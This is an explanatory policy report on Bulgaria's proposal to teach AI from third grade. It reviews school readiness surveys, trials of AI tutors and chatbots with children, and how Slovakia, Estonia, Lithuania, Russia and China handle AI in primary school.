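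When the researchers asked pupils for suggestions, many proposed rules, such as using AI only with the teacher's permission or clear instructions, forbidding it in tests, and checking what it produces. In the focus groups, pupils who had received guidance from their school seemed the most critical of AI. The guidance may have helped, but schools that give it are probably better at teaching critical thinking anyway.

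When asked about the main ethical risks, 57% of managers named unsuitable content or risky conversations and 50% named deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Both risks matter for young children. Managers were less worried about cheating than one might expect. Teachers reported that some parents have forbidden their children to use AI at all, and only 56% of managers and administrators agreed that their school gives parents clear information about it.

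Antoaneta Kalenderova, the head of a private school in Sofia, told BNR that her pupils may use AI to find people and sources on an essay topic but must write the essay themselves. She favours the approach of the International Baccalaureate programme, which has pupils state the question they put to the AI. "Write me an essay" shows that the work isn't the pupil's own. Asking for three scientists who have written on the topic is acceptable, because it only saves time on the search.

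The rule costs nothing, and any state school could adopt it. It is also easy to understand, because the pupil's question is what gets judged. But a pupil can leave questions out, and a chatbot can get the three scientists wrong, so the pupil still has to look them up. Kalenderova was also describing only her own school, and BNR's article doesn't include results, pupils' views or which grades follow the rule. Writing essays from sources is work for older pupils, but third-graders might adapt the idea by making a habit of telling the teacher what they asked the computer.

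### Equipment that pupils cannot reach

Adults and pupils in the BASSCOM survey seem to describe different schools:

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Pupils | Teachers | Managers and administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school's internet works well | 2.86 | 4.27 | 4.49 |
| The school has the devices people need | 3.02 | 4.26 | 4.44 |

Pupils and teachers were not asked identical questions. The pupils' statement about devices mentioned using AI when they need to, while the teachers' was about having enough devices for work. But in all 57 schools where both groups answered, teachers' overall ratings of technology were higher than pupils', by 1.14 points on average and by at least 0.28.

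Both groups may be right, because a teacher has a laptop and a good connection at her desk, while her pupils might get into the computer room once a week, where the connection can slow down when twenty-five of them log in together. In the focus groups, pupils often said that their school officially had equipment but they had no access to it. Some described rooms full of very old computers, while others said their school had a device for every pupil.

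For lessons with AI, the pupils' answers are better evidence because pupils would have to use the equipment. The study classes 33 of the 53 schools with all three groups as "integrated" in technology, the top label, and none as "basic". But a school can earn the top label through high marks from its staff even if its pupils can't get online.

The World Bank's report adds the differences between town and country that the BASSCOM study leaves out. In results it dates to 2024, 62% of rural principals said that poor internet access hindered learning, compared with 29% of urban ones. The World Bank's team gathered material from April to June 2025, through interviews with experts and officials and a review of existing research, so many of its figures are considerably older than the report:

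- In spring 2020, principals working with disadvantaged communities said that in almost a fifth of their schools, most pupils could not afford an internet plan.
- In 2021, 46% of Roma pupils and 43% of ethnic Turkish pupils had only a smartphone for online lessons.
- In 2022, 29% of Bulgarian adults had at least basic digital skills, compared with an EU average of 56%.

The first two figures describe the pandemic, and the state has since bought many more devices. One programme supplied more than 85,000 between 2021 and 2023, and by 2022 Bulgaria had more devices per pupil than the OECD average. The older figures are still a useful warning about homework. If a third-grade teacher sets AI homework, some children will have a laptop and a parent who can help, while others will have to share a phone with their family.

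Schools also need to replace devices as they wear out, but the OECD has warned that many in Bulgaria have no lasting source of money for this. The World Bank recommends budgeting to replace every device after four or five years, and those from the 2021–2023 programme are already reaching that age.

The World Bank found that teachers also have too little good digital material in Bulgarian and often use outdated files or make their own. The shortage affects the youngest pupils most because, unlike many sixteen-year-olds, nine-year-olds usually can't use a website in English. The national exams also don't test digital skills, so teachers tend to treat AI projects as an extra.

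### What the researchers recommend

Afrikanov and Lenkova's main recommendation is a short national framework that defines which uses of AI are acceptable for each kind of schoolwork. Every school would add a practical policy of two or three pages, a procedure for incidents, and a coordinator or coordinating team. Pupils would help write the rules.

The two researchers want teachers to get fewer general courses and more help with designing assignments, assessing work that AI could have written and managing AI in class. They say primary and lower secondary teachers, and those with long careers, need training of their own. They also want the ministry to provide a bank of sample tasks for each subject and stage, and to define the minimum that pupils should know about AI at the end of each stage, including primary. An amended Ordinance No. 5 would define that minimum.

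Most of the recommendations follow fairly directly from the answers. The recommendation to provide centrally approved or licensed tools needs more scrutiny, because BASSCOM represents companies that could sell them. Among managers and administrators who gave a meaningful answer about the support they need, 28.9% did name central licences or approved tools, but 44.5% named training.

The study does include points that a company selling software might not welcome, though. It rates ethical safeguards as schools' weakest area and stresses that technology alone achieves little. Industry influence may show more in what the surveys left out. They cover at length how schools could introduce AI well, but barely address whether some grades would be better off without it.

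The World Bank's report has a similar problem, because it passes on some claims from interviewees who run companies that sell to schools. The chief executive of one children's learning platform said that pupils' logical thinking improved by 30% in three months, and the report repeats this without explaining how the improvement was measured.

### Ready for some lessons, not for others

The World Bank places Bulgaria in "emergence", the third of its four stages of readiness for AI in education, but its own evidence fits the second stage better. A country in the third stage has a coherent national strategy for AI in education, with targets and dedicated money, and gives teachers practical training. A country in the second has partial guidelines, uneven internet access and mostly basic training. The World Bank found that Bulgaria lacked long-term funding and coordination, and its first recommendation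 is that the ministry write a plan with targets and deadlines. The €126 million project has since provided funding, but schools still have no binding rules on AI, and the draft is unresolved.

Sources also disagree about whether the ministry's Digital Backpack platform already has AI features. The BASSCOM study describes existing AI modules that write tests and detect learning difficulties early. In 2025, however, the World Bank listed comparable features as possible future additions, and in March 2026 the ministry's directors were still promising early detection. Among the statements about technology, managers and administrators gave their lowest rating, 3.58, to the one that their school uses systems with AI features. The modules were probably planned or partly built, but not yet in everyday use.

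For third grade, readiness depends on which kind of lesson the ministry has in mind:

| Lesson | What is in place | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher prepares worksheets with AI | Many teachers already do this, and staff rate their equipment highly | Time to check the results |
| The class discusses an AI answer on paper or on the big screen | Needs one computer at most | Practice in teaching pupils to check AI, and sample lessons in Bulgarian |
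| Each pupil uses an AI tool | Some schools have a device for every pupil | Reliable access elsewhere, suitable accounts, rules that pupils know |
| AI helps to mark pupils' work | A few teachers use it for assessment and feedback | Procedures for mistakes and complaints, and an agreed policy |

Schools could start with the first two next September if the ministry gave primary teachers good examples and time to try them. The third would work in some schools and fail in others, probably most often in villages, where the internet is worse. Marking is the least urgent in third grade, because the texts are short and teachers learn a lot about their pupils by reading them.

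## Does AI help or harm children's learning?

AI can help or harm learning, depending largely on whether pupils still do the thinking themselves. In trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, teenagers who used a chatbot as a tutor in teacher-guided lessons learned more than pupils without it. In a Turkish trial, teenagers who could ask for the answer learned less. Researchers know far less about nine-year-olds, and most of what they know comes from studies of practice programs and AI that helps adult tutors, not chatbots.

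In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University counted 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and none of the studies of tools for pupils lists a grade below fifth. The review also found no evidence on whether gains last beyond the short term. The draft is based on the assumption that AI can support pupils' thinking without replacing it. Some evidence supports this for fifteen-year-olds, but for third-graders the ministry would have to argue mostly by analogy.

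### Primary pupils

The best evidence on children of about nine comes from England. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested an online mathematics tutor called Maths-Whizz with 10,369 pupils in 63 primary schools. Some year groups in each school used it while the others had only their usual lessons. The program works out each child's "maths age", keeps adjusting the level, pace and order of the exercises, and gives feedback on each one. It is an older kind of AI than a chatbot, and a child can't ask it to do her homework.

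Pupils with access to Maths-Whizz gained 0.08 standard deviations, according to *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*, a summary from the Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On a test with an average of 60 points out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of pupils score between 45 and 75, and a gain of 0.08 standard deviations is 1.2 points. A child in the middle of a hundred pupils ranked by score would overtake about three others with that gain. The foundation equates this gain to one extra month of progress.

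That gain is small, though a month's progress can justify a cheap program. Children eligible for free school meals, a common sign of low family income, gained 0.14, or two months. But EEF reports that pupils used the program on top of their normal lessons, for an average of 32 minutes a week. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the software from that of the extra practice, which a teacher could also provide on paper.

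An American trial of an AI reading tutor mostly showed how hard it is to get young children to use one. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, studied 355 pupils in first to fifth grade in two school districts over 14 to 31 weeks. Each child was supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others had a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading. Of those working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never opened the program. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Helpers raised this by one minute in the first district and four in the second, and reading scores did not improve.

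Every child in that trial had access to the AI tutor, so it doesn't show whether the tutor works. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The study doesn't name the platform or the model behind it. Among the children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be the better pupils. If Bulgaria's ministry bought logins for every third-grader, it could easily pay for a program that few of them open, least of all the weakest readers.

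Some evidence suggests that a chatbot designed for young children can help them learn. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on training primary mathematics teachers, describes a study in which primary pupils did better on word problems with a ChatGPT-based system that adapted its help to the child. But one study is not much to base a national plan on, especially if the pupils did better only while they had the tool.

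Results for slightly older children are more encouraging. Schechter and colleagues studied 2,045 American sixth-graders, aged about eleven or twelve, some of whom used an AI reading and writing program called Coursemojo while others had ordinary English lessons. The program asks questions about a text the class is reading, offers support and comments on the answers. Its users scored about eight points higher on a state English test. Walker and colleagues found a 10.5-point difference on the state test in a study of 2,771 pupils, but no significant difference on a separate standardised test. The pupils were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

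### AI that advises the adult

A tutor can use AI to help teach a child without the child talking to it. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave an AI adviser to human tutors who taught mathematics by chat. Their 1,013 pupils were in third to sixth grade in the southern United States and had fallen behind in mathematics. When a child made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies, then use one, edit it or ignore them all. The tool sent part of the conversation to an outside company's language model, which must date from spring 2024 or earlier.

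The researchers gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, chosen at random, for seven weeks. At the end of a lesson, pupils had to pass a short test to move on to the next topic. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool, compared with 62% with tutors who didn't. The increase was larger for the lowest-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool more often asked children to explain their reasoning and less often gave empty praise such as "good try".

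This is good evidence that AI can improve a nine-year-old's lesson even if the child doesn't use it. But the pupils' end-of-year scores did not rise significantly. Most pupils had only a few sessions with a tutor who had the tool, so the trial was very unlikely to detect an effect on those scores. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the grade and needed simplifying. A third-grade teacher who uses AI to prepare lessons would also have to simplify its suggestions.

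Google's LearnLM team and the British learning company Eedi went further and had the AI write the messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools who used LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor read every message before the pupil saw it, and approved 76.4% with no more than two characters changed. On later, harder topics, pupils with the supervised AI succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 61% for pupils with human tutors and 56% for those who got fixed hints, according to *Research Notes* from the SCALE Initiative, a Stanford research group. This safeguard is hard to copy in a classroom, because a teacher can't check every message to twenty children before they see it.

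Bulgarian teachers who spoke to BNT mostly wanted AI for preparing worksheets, and studies of AI in lesson preparation show mixed results. Roy and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved English science teachers 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, about 31%, with no detectable loss of quality. Sungu and colleagues gave Turkish teachers a chatbot built on GPT-4o for one semester and then looked at their 2,816 pupils, from fifth to twelfth grade. Nobody had told the pupils that their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores did not change, but the pupils became less motivated and less confident, and scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers, as Walker and colleagues report.

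The Turkish teachers mostly had the chatbot generate materials and accepted them with little revision. That may be why the lessons got worse, though the trial can't prove it. The tutors in the American trial had to choose a reply to a particular child's mistake, while a teacher can print a whole worksheet without considering what any particular child needs. Petinka Karcheva's division worksheets would be closer to the American case, provided she bases them on her own pupils' mistakes and checks them.

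### Teenagers with a chatbot

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Turkish high schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in a scientific journal the following year, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand pupils into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used a GPT-4 chatbot that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answer, and the third practised without AI. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions over a semester, and all took tests on the material without AI.

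| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% more than pupils without AI | 17% lower than pupils without AI |
| GPT-4 with hints | 127% more than pupils without AI | About the same as pupils without AI |

The practice figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the test loss as 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil ranked in the middle of a group of 100 down about eight places.

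Judged by the practice sheets alone, both chatbots would have looked like a great success. The hint version, often cited as the solution, prevented most of the harm, but its users learned no more than pupils who had no AI, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. According to SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD's 2026 review of digital education found that better work with AI often leads to no lasting gain, and sometimes to a loss.

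Chatbots that coach instead of answering can also fail because pupils don't talk to them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. The AI group practised on Khan Academy, a free learning website, with its tutor Khanmigo, originally built on GPT-4. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about as much as pupils typically gain from the same website without AI. The typical pupil wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question.

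Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI got much better results by making the chatbot part of a lesson. Their trial in Sierra Leone, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older. Within each school and grade, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the goal, pupils worked in pairs with the chatbot, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro until Google updated it to 3.0 Pro.

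The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations on a test that an outside organisation designed and ran. That would move a pupil ranked in the middle of a hundred up about ten places. Google's team equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, because pupils in poorer countries typically learn little in a year. The English foundation's conversion would make it only about three months, which is probably a better guide for Bulgaria. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and Google makes the product.

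Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. From the figures Google's team gives, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained about 0.06, while a pupil one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45. In a Bulgarian class where many children struggle, gains like these could leave the weakest pupils further behind.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested after-school English sessions in Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied the opening prompt, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor, and walked around the room to keep pupils on task. On a paper test afterwards, the pupils were 0.24 standard deviations ahead in English.

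The comparison group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from up to 18 more hours of English. Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils assigned to the two groups took the final test (64% of the AI group and 50% of the comparison group). The effect was still positive after the researchers corrected for the missing pupils. The trial shows that combining a chatbot, a teacher and extra time can work, but it is weak evidence for replacing an ordinary lesson with a chatbot.

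### Why the same tool can help or harm

A pupil learns a method by recalling the steps, trying them and finding out whether they worked. She still does most of that work if she gets a hint, but with a finished answer she only has to copy. This is the simplest explanation of the Turkish result, but finished answers don't always hurt learning. Walker and colleagues report that when Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5 with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. A full solution can teach students who study it, but those who want to finish a worksheet have little reason to do so.

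Quick feedback can help too. A child who forgets to carry a digit can repeat the mistake on twenty sums before the teacher sees her exercise book, while a program can catch it on the first. But talking with an AI tutor takes time. In another trial, with 6,997 American pupils in sixth to eighth grade, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a practice program. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, and on a later test they had learned no more overall than pupils without it.

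AI is most likely to harm learning when pupils use it to avoid the effort that would have taught them something. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay, mainly ChatGPT with GPT-4o, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who asked for explanations but faded among those who had the chatbot write for them. However, the students chose how to use it, and keener students may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

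Pupils are poor judges of whether their use of AI helps them learn. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Walker and colleagues report that the pupils found the chatbot more helpful than note-taking, but those who used it alone understood and remembered the least.

AI can also make mistakes that children don't notice. A child who reads that Khan Asparuh founded the Bulgarian state in 861 instead of 681 will notice the error only if she already knows the date. Current models would rarely get such a famous fact wrong. They are more likely to get obscure details wrong, which a child is least likely to know. She also has less reason to look for mistakes as they become rarer.

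Most of these trials used much weaker models than pupils have in late 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes and explains more clearly, so pupils who ask for explanations should now learn more. But it also does homework better, so pupils are more tempted to let it do theirs and teachers are less likely to notice. Bastani and colleagues wrote that the Turkish pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch", and a more reliable chatbot is more tempting to use that way. The newest trial with classroom lessons, in Sierra Leone, is encouraging mainly because teachers organised what pupils did with the AI.

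### What is different at nine

A nine-year-old who relies on AI for division may never learn it properly, and she will need it for fractions within a few years. Relying on AI for writing carries the same risk. Third-graders are still learning what a paragraph is, so they are less able than older pupils to compare a chatbot's paragraph with one of their own.

Chatbots are much harder for a nine-year-old to use than for a college student because of the reading involved. College students read about 250 words a minute, so a 150-word reply takes them a little over half a minute. A nine-year-old who reads 90 words a minute needs more than a minute and a half. A weak reader needs even longer and has little attention left to judge whether the answer is true. The chatbot could read its answer aloud, but then the child gets no reading practice.

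A pupil has to notice what she doesn't understand before she can ask about it. This skill, which psychologists call metacognition, is still developing in primary school. The paper on training primary teachers warns that younger pupils may therefore be less critical of what a chatbot tells them. Middle-school pupils in Tennessee mostly sent their tutor bare answers, so third-graders are unlikely to ask better questions without help.

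Some differences favour younger children. They do most of their schoolwork in front of a teacher and get less homework, so they have fewer chances to cheat. Rismanchian and colleagues studied an American mathematics platform whose users range from fifth grade to college. After ChatGPT's release, it was the older students who spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot, and they later did worse on such problems in supervised tests. Poorer pupils, unusually, gained more than others from Maths-Whizz, which was used with children as young as six.

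Results for teenagers, good or bad, may not apply to nine-year-olds. POST, the research service of the UK Parliament, notes that the effects of AI feedback vary considerably with pupils' age and subject. Being given finished answers would probably harm a third-grader's learning more than a teenager's, and open conversation with AI would probably help her less. Well-designed practice may suit both ages equally well.

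### Do lessons about AI teach children about AI?

All of this concerns learning with AI, but under the draft, pupils would also learn about it. The Nigerian trial is one of the few that also measured this. In the first session, teachers explained what Copilot could do and warned that it could invent facts, give biased answers and lead pupils to rely on it too much. At the end, pupils in the programme were 0.31 standard deviations ahead in their knowledge of AI, a bigger gain than in English.

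The pupils could be expected to learn more about AI than the comparison group, which had no lessons on it. The questions were multiple-choice, so, like the BASSCOM survey, they could not show whether a pupil would catch a chatbot's mistake. De Simone and colleagues also can't tell how much pupils learned from the teacher's introduction and how much from using the chatbot. A ministry would need to know this before deciding whether nine-year-olds should use a chatbot themselves.

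Two small studies of American university students suggest what might be worth teaching. Islam and colleagues had some students answer questions on their own before consulting AI, and those students later rated the AI as less credible than did students who could use it freely. A third-grade teacher with one computer could do the same by having everyone write down an answer before she shows the class the chatbot's. This would need testing, because trusting AI less is useful only if children get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

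Walker and colleagues report that Anand and Idan found that students who were better at questioning a chatbot and verifying its answers also learned more from it. If these AI literacy skills cause better learning, teaching them early could help children in every later subject. But most of the students were engineers, and those who questioned the chatbot well may have learned more simply because they were good at studying.

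### Starting at nine or waiting

The best argument for starting at nine is that teachers can shape children's habits early. Most older pupils in the Bulgarian survey taught themselves to use AI, and many use it to finish tasks faster. A teacher who reaches children earlier can make "try first, then ask" an ordinary classroom rule, like showing your working in mathematics. In third grade, the class teacher can apply it in every subject. If schools wait, some children will learn good habits from their parents, but others will learn to copy its answers.

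But nobody knows whether a habit taught at nine lasts until fifteen, when the homework is harder and no teacher is watching. A lesson at eleven or twelve, closer to when pupils need it, might work just as well. The rule also doesn't require an account for each child. Stronger pupils gained more in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, so giving every nine-year-old a chatbot could widen the gap that an early start is meant to close.

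People who favor waiting can reply that children need the basics before they can use AI well. Judging an answer takes close reading and some knowledge of the subject. An hour of reading in third grade helps with both, and pupils can learn to operate a chatbot in an afternoon when they are older. Hamsa Bastani, a researcher on the Turkish trial, told Knowledge at Wharton that she worries people who lean on AI "won't actually build those fundamental skills" they need to use it effectively.

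Waiting would also allow time for better evidence. EEF's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI* describes an "urgent evidence gap" and announces up to £2.5 million for studies of how generative AI affects learning, including whether pupils leave too much of their thinking to it. The foundation expects the first findings in 2027. Bulgaria's revised syllabuses are not due in classrooms until September 2028, so the ministry could read those findings first without delaying the syllabuses.

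The weakness of this case is that children can use chatbots before schools teach them how. A nine-year-old can borrow her older brother's phone and have a chatbot do her homework, and a school that waits until she is thirteen may have four years of copying to undo. Research will also always lag behind the technology, since a trial that reports in 2027 will have used the models of 2026. How much this matters depends on how many Bulgarian third-graders already use chatbots at home, which is unknown. Waiting a couple of years would do little harm if few do, but if most do, they need at least a lesson on when not to use one, whatever the ministry decides about AI in class.

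## How do other countries bring AI into primary school?

Slovakia has already added AI to its national curriculum, a decision Bulgaria's ministry has yet to make. The amended Slovak curriculum took effect in March 2026, the month the Bulgarian draft went out for comment. Estonia and Russia chose to start with older pupils, and Lithuania leaves most of the rules to schools.

| Country | Starting point | Separate subject? | Who uses the AI tool | Binding? | Teacher training |
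|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria (draft) | Third grade, age about 9 | Apparently not | Not settled | Only if the minister adopts it | Promised, with no hours or numbers |
| Slovakia | First to third grade, ages 6 to 9 | No | Pupils, with a teacher guiding them | Yes | Courses planned from spring 2026 |
| Estonia (AI Leap) | Tenth grade, age about 16 | No | Pupils | Covers every upper secondary school, but teachers decide how much to use it | Started five months before pupils got access |
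| Lithuania | No set grade | No | Pupils, if the teacher allows it | No | Online training in the tools the state has bought |
| Russia | Fifth grade, age about 11, from 2027 | Yes | Not announced | Yes | Not announced |

### Slovakia's first year

Slovak primary school has nine grades, split into three cycles (1–3, 4–5 and 6–9). Children start at six, so the first AI aims apply to pupils younger than Bulgaria's third-graders.

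The Slovak Ministry of Education says that by the end of the first cycle, pupils should recognise everyday technologies that use AI and know that machines learn from data. They also write simple prompts, or instructions for an AI tool, with a teacher's guidance. Schools should stress that AI has no human qualities and can't replace real relationships. In the second cycle, pupils use generative AI as a learning assistant with the teacher's support and practise checking information against several sources. By ninth grade, they should be able to choose a suitable tool, recognise manipulation and be open about using AI in their work.

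A Slovak teacher can see from the country's sequence that a third-grader has to write a prompt but does not yet have to use a chatbot to study. The public accounts of the Bulgarian draft contain no such sequence. Age is still a problem even with one, because fourth-graders are nine or ten, well below the minimum age of 13 that UNESCO suggests for independent conversations with AI. A lot therefore depends on how closely the teacher supervises them.

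Slovakia also chose the compromise that would suit Bulgaria. In its roadmap for 2026, the Slovak ministry adds AI to Informatics, the existing computing subject, as well as to other subjects. The Informatics teacher is therefore clearly responsible for explaining how AI works.

Slovakia's education ministry launched its AI plan in September 2025 and wanted primary and secondary schools to start teaching about AI only a year later, in 2026/27, according to Eurydice's *Slovakia* (2025). Secondary schools have since been given until September 2027, but primary schools kept the original date. Systematic teacher training was due to begin only between April and June 2026, so many teachers probably had to start before they had finished a course.

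The roadmap also includes a national project to test AI tools in schools, study how they affect learning and give extra support to less developed regions. The project was due to start that same spring, too late for its findings to shape the new aims.

Slovakia's ministry changed the rules within a year, but nobody appears to have published results from the first months of teaching or checked how many schools began on time. It is still unclear whether nine-year-olds learn anything useful from the change. If Bulgaria's revised syllabuses reach classrooms in September 2028, its ministry can first study two full years of Slovak experience.

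### Estonia begins with sixteen-year-olds

Estonia's AI Leap, a national programme launched in 2025, began with about 20,000 pupils in tenth and eleventh grade. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial AI tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. The organisers feared that pupils with weak study skills would rely on chatbots and fall further behind. Bulgaria's readiness study makes a similar argument, but Estonia applied it only to the ages where it knew pupils used AI heavily.

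Pupils get an application that the programme built with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. If a pupil asks for an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as prompting pupils to find their own mistakes, and the developers keep testing the application against these criteria. It replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the conversations.

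Bulgaria can probably learn most from the order of events. Upper secondary teachers received paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025, along with training and groups in each school to compare what worked. Parliament then had to change the law in December because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal lessons. Pupils got access in late January 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that school principals run the programme locally, while nine regional managers organise seminars and meetings between schools.

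By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts, but only 7,700 pupils had. Just under half of those pupils used the application each week, or fewer than one in five of the pupils it was meant for. The organisers say they aren't trying to increase use for its own sake, so low use is not a failure by their own standard. But pupils in Tennessee also made little use of a chatbot that coached them, and Estonian teenagers can still use ordinary ChatGPT at home.

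It is still unknown whether the pupils learned more. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs. The findings were due later in 2026 and do not appear to be out yet. OpenAI also supplies the technology, which is a reason to read them carefully.

Estonia's pilot year cost €4 million, half of it from private partners. That is about €200 per pupil, including the teachers' share, while Bulgaria's whole digital project has roughly €45 per pupil a year. At the Estonian rate, a programme for all Bulgarian pupils from third to twelfth grade would cost about €117 million a year, nearly as much as the project's budget for all four years. A larger country could surely negotiate a better price, but probably not one low enough to cover everyone.

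Estonia's AI Leap was due to add 10,000 new tenth-graders and 28,000 vocational students in autumn 2026. That expansion covers more schools for teenagers, but not younger children. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* promised AI tools for "all schools", which could easily be read to include primary schools. AI Leap does not forbid primary teachers to use AI, but it provides nothing for their pupils.

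### Russia plans a separate course

Russia will require all pupils from fifth grade to take a course called "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security" from 1 September 2027, according to the state outlet RT. Education minister Sergey Kravtsov said the textbook was a joint project with the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology companies. Companies that profit from AI are thus helping to explain it to children, as with the Intel lessons on Bulgaria's portal.

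Kravtsov told a technology forum in October that computing, technology, biology and safety lessons already included AI topics, the state news agency RIA Novosti reports. He said primary school children learn about the technologies around them in a general subject called "The World Around Us". He did not mention any use of chatbots at that age.

A separate course, like computer modelling in Bulgaria, is easy to check because it has a textbook and a place in the timetable. But teachers of other subjects may leave AI to that course. A pupil could then learn about false quotations there and still paste one into her history homework.

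### Lithuania leaves it to schools

Lithuania has issued guidelines for using AI in schools without making AI lessons compulsory. The January 2026 guidelines are meant to help each school write its own AI policy, which is optional, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Education, Science and Sport's *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026). The ministry proposes that pupils use AI only with the teacher's permission, after agreeing on which tools to use and how the teacher will assess the work. For example, a pupil might note that ChatGPT helped her find ideas but that she did the analysis herself.

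Each school's head approves a list of permitted tools. A tool can't go on the list if it recognises emotions, uses biometric data to track people or lacks a declaration that it meets data protection rules. The ministry supplies a model list, and heads can ask a virtual assistant to help them judge a tool's risks. This is a cheaper version of what Bulgaria's ombudsman wanted. A village school would get more help than in Bulgaria, but it would still be responsible for the final check.

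The Lithuanian state is also renewing 330,000 software licences for pupils, which now include Microsoft's Copilot Chat. That would be enough for nearly every pupil in the country, but Microsoft's age limit may prevent nine-year-olds from using the chatbot.

In Lithuania, a survey before the guidelines came out found that about 68% of teachers used AI for their work, but only around 4% of schools had a policy on it. The 39% in the Bulgarian readiness study is higher, but it refers to "internal rules", which could mean less than a policy, so Bulgaria isn't necessarily ahead. Researchers at Klaipėda University are testing an AI platform in 36 Lithuanian schools. The trial may eventually show whether the platform helps pupils, but the ministry reports no results so far.

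### Early lessons, later use

China starts AI lessons early but restricts how primary pupils use AI tools. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, starting in first grade. Schools may teach AI separately or within subjects such as science. In guidelines from May 2025, the national education ministry barred primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own but allowed teachers to use them in class.

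China's rules include AI lessons from first grade but no chatbots for young children. These decisions are consistent, because a six-year-old can understand that a computer learns to recognise cats from thousands of labelled pictures without having her own chatbot. Bulgaria could do the same by starting lessons about AI in third grade and letting pupils use AI tools themselves only from a later grade. The Chinese ministry has not compared this approach with any other, so its rules are not evidence that it works better.

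*Lessons on AI for Elementary Students* (Prothero, 2026) describes American teachers who are trying out AI lessons with young children. They use AI to engage pupils and reinforce what they are learning, and they also teach them how it works. Parents, policymakers and medical experts worry that AI platforms aren't safe for young children and that pupils already spend too much time on screens at school.

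### What the OECD and the Commission recommend

The AI literacy framework that the OECD and the European Commission published on 18 June 2026 is the closest thing to an international standard. It covers primary and secondary school and contains 19 competences in four areas, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. ZUOV, the Serbian Institute for the Improvement of Education, says the framework isn't a binding regulation and doesn't prescribe one way of teaching.

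Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each. The basic activities in the AILit Framework, as its publishers call it, give a good idea of what the four areas mean:

| Area | Competences | A basic activity | Bulgarian aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the teacher's method | Close match: critical and ethical interaction |
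| Create with AI | 4 | Compare the replies to two versions of a prompt | Close match: AI as a support for learning |
| Manage AI | 4 | Discuss whether AI could help predict the weather or comfort a friend | Partial match: pupils should still do the learning |
| Shape AI | 4 | Choose the data for a tool that sorts recycling | No sign of it in public accounts |

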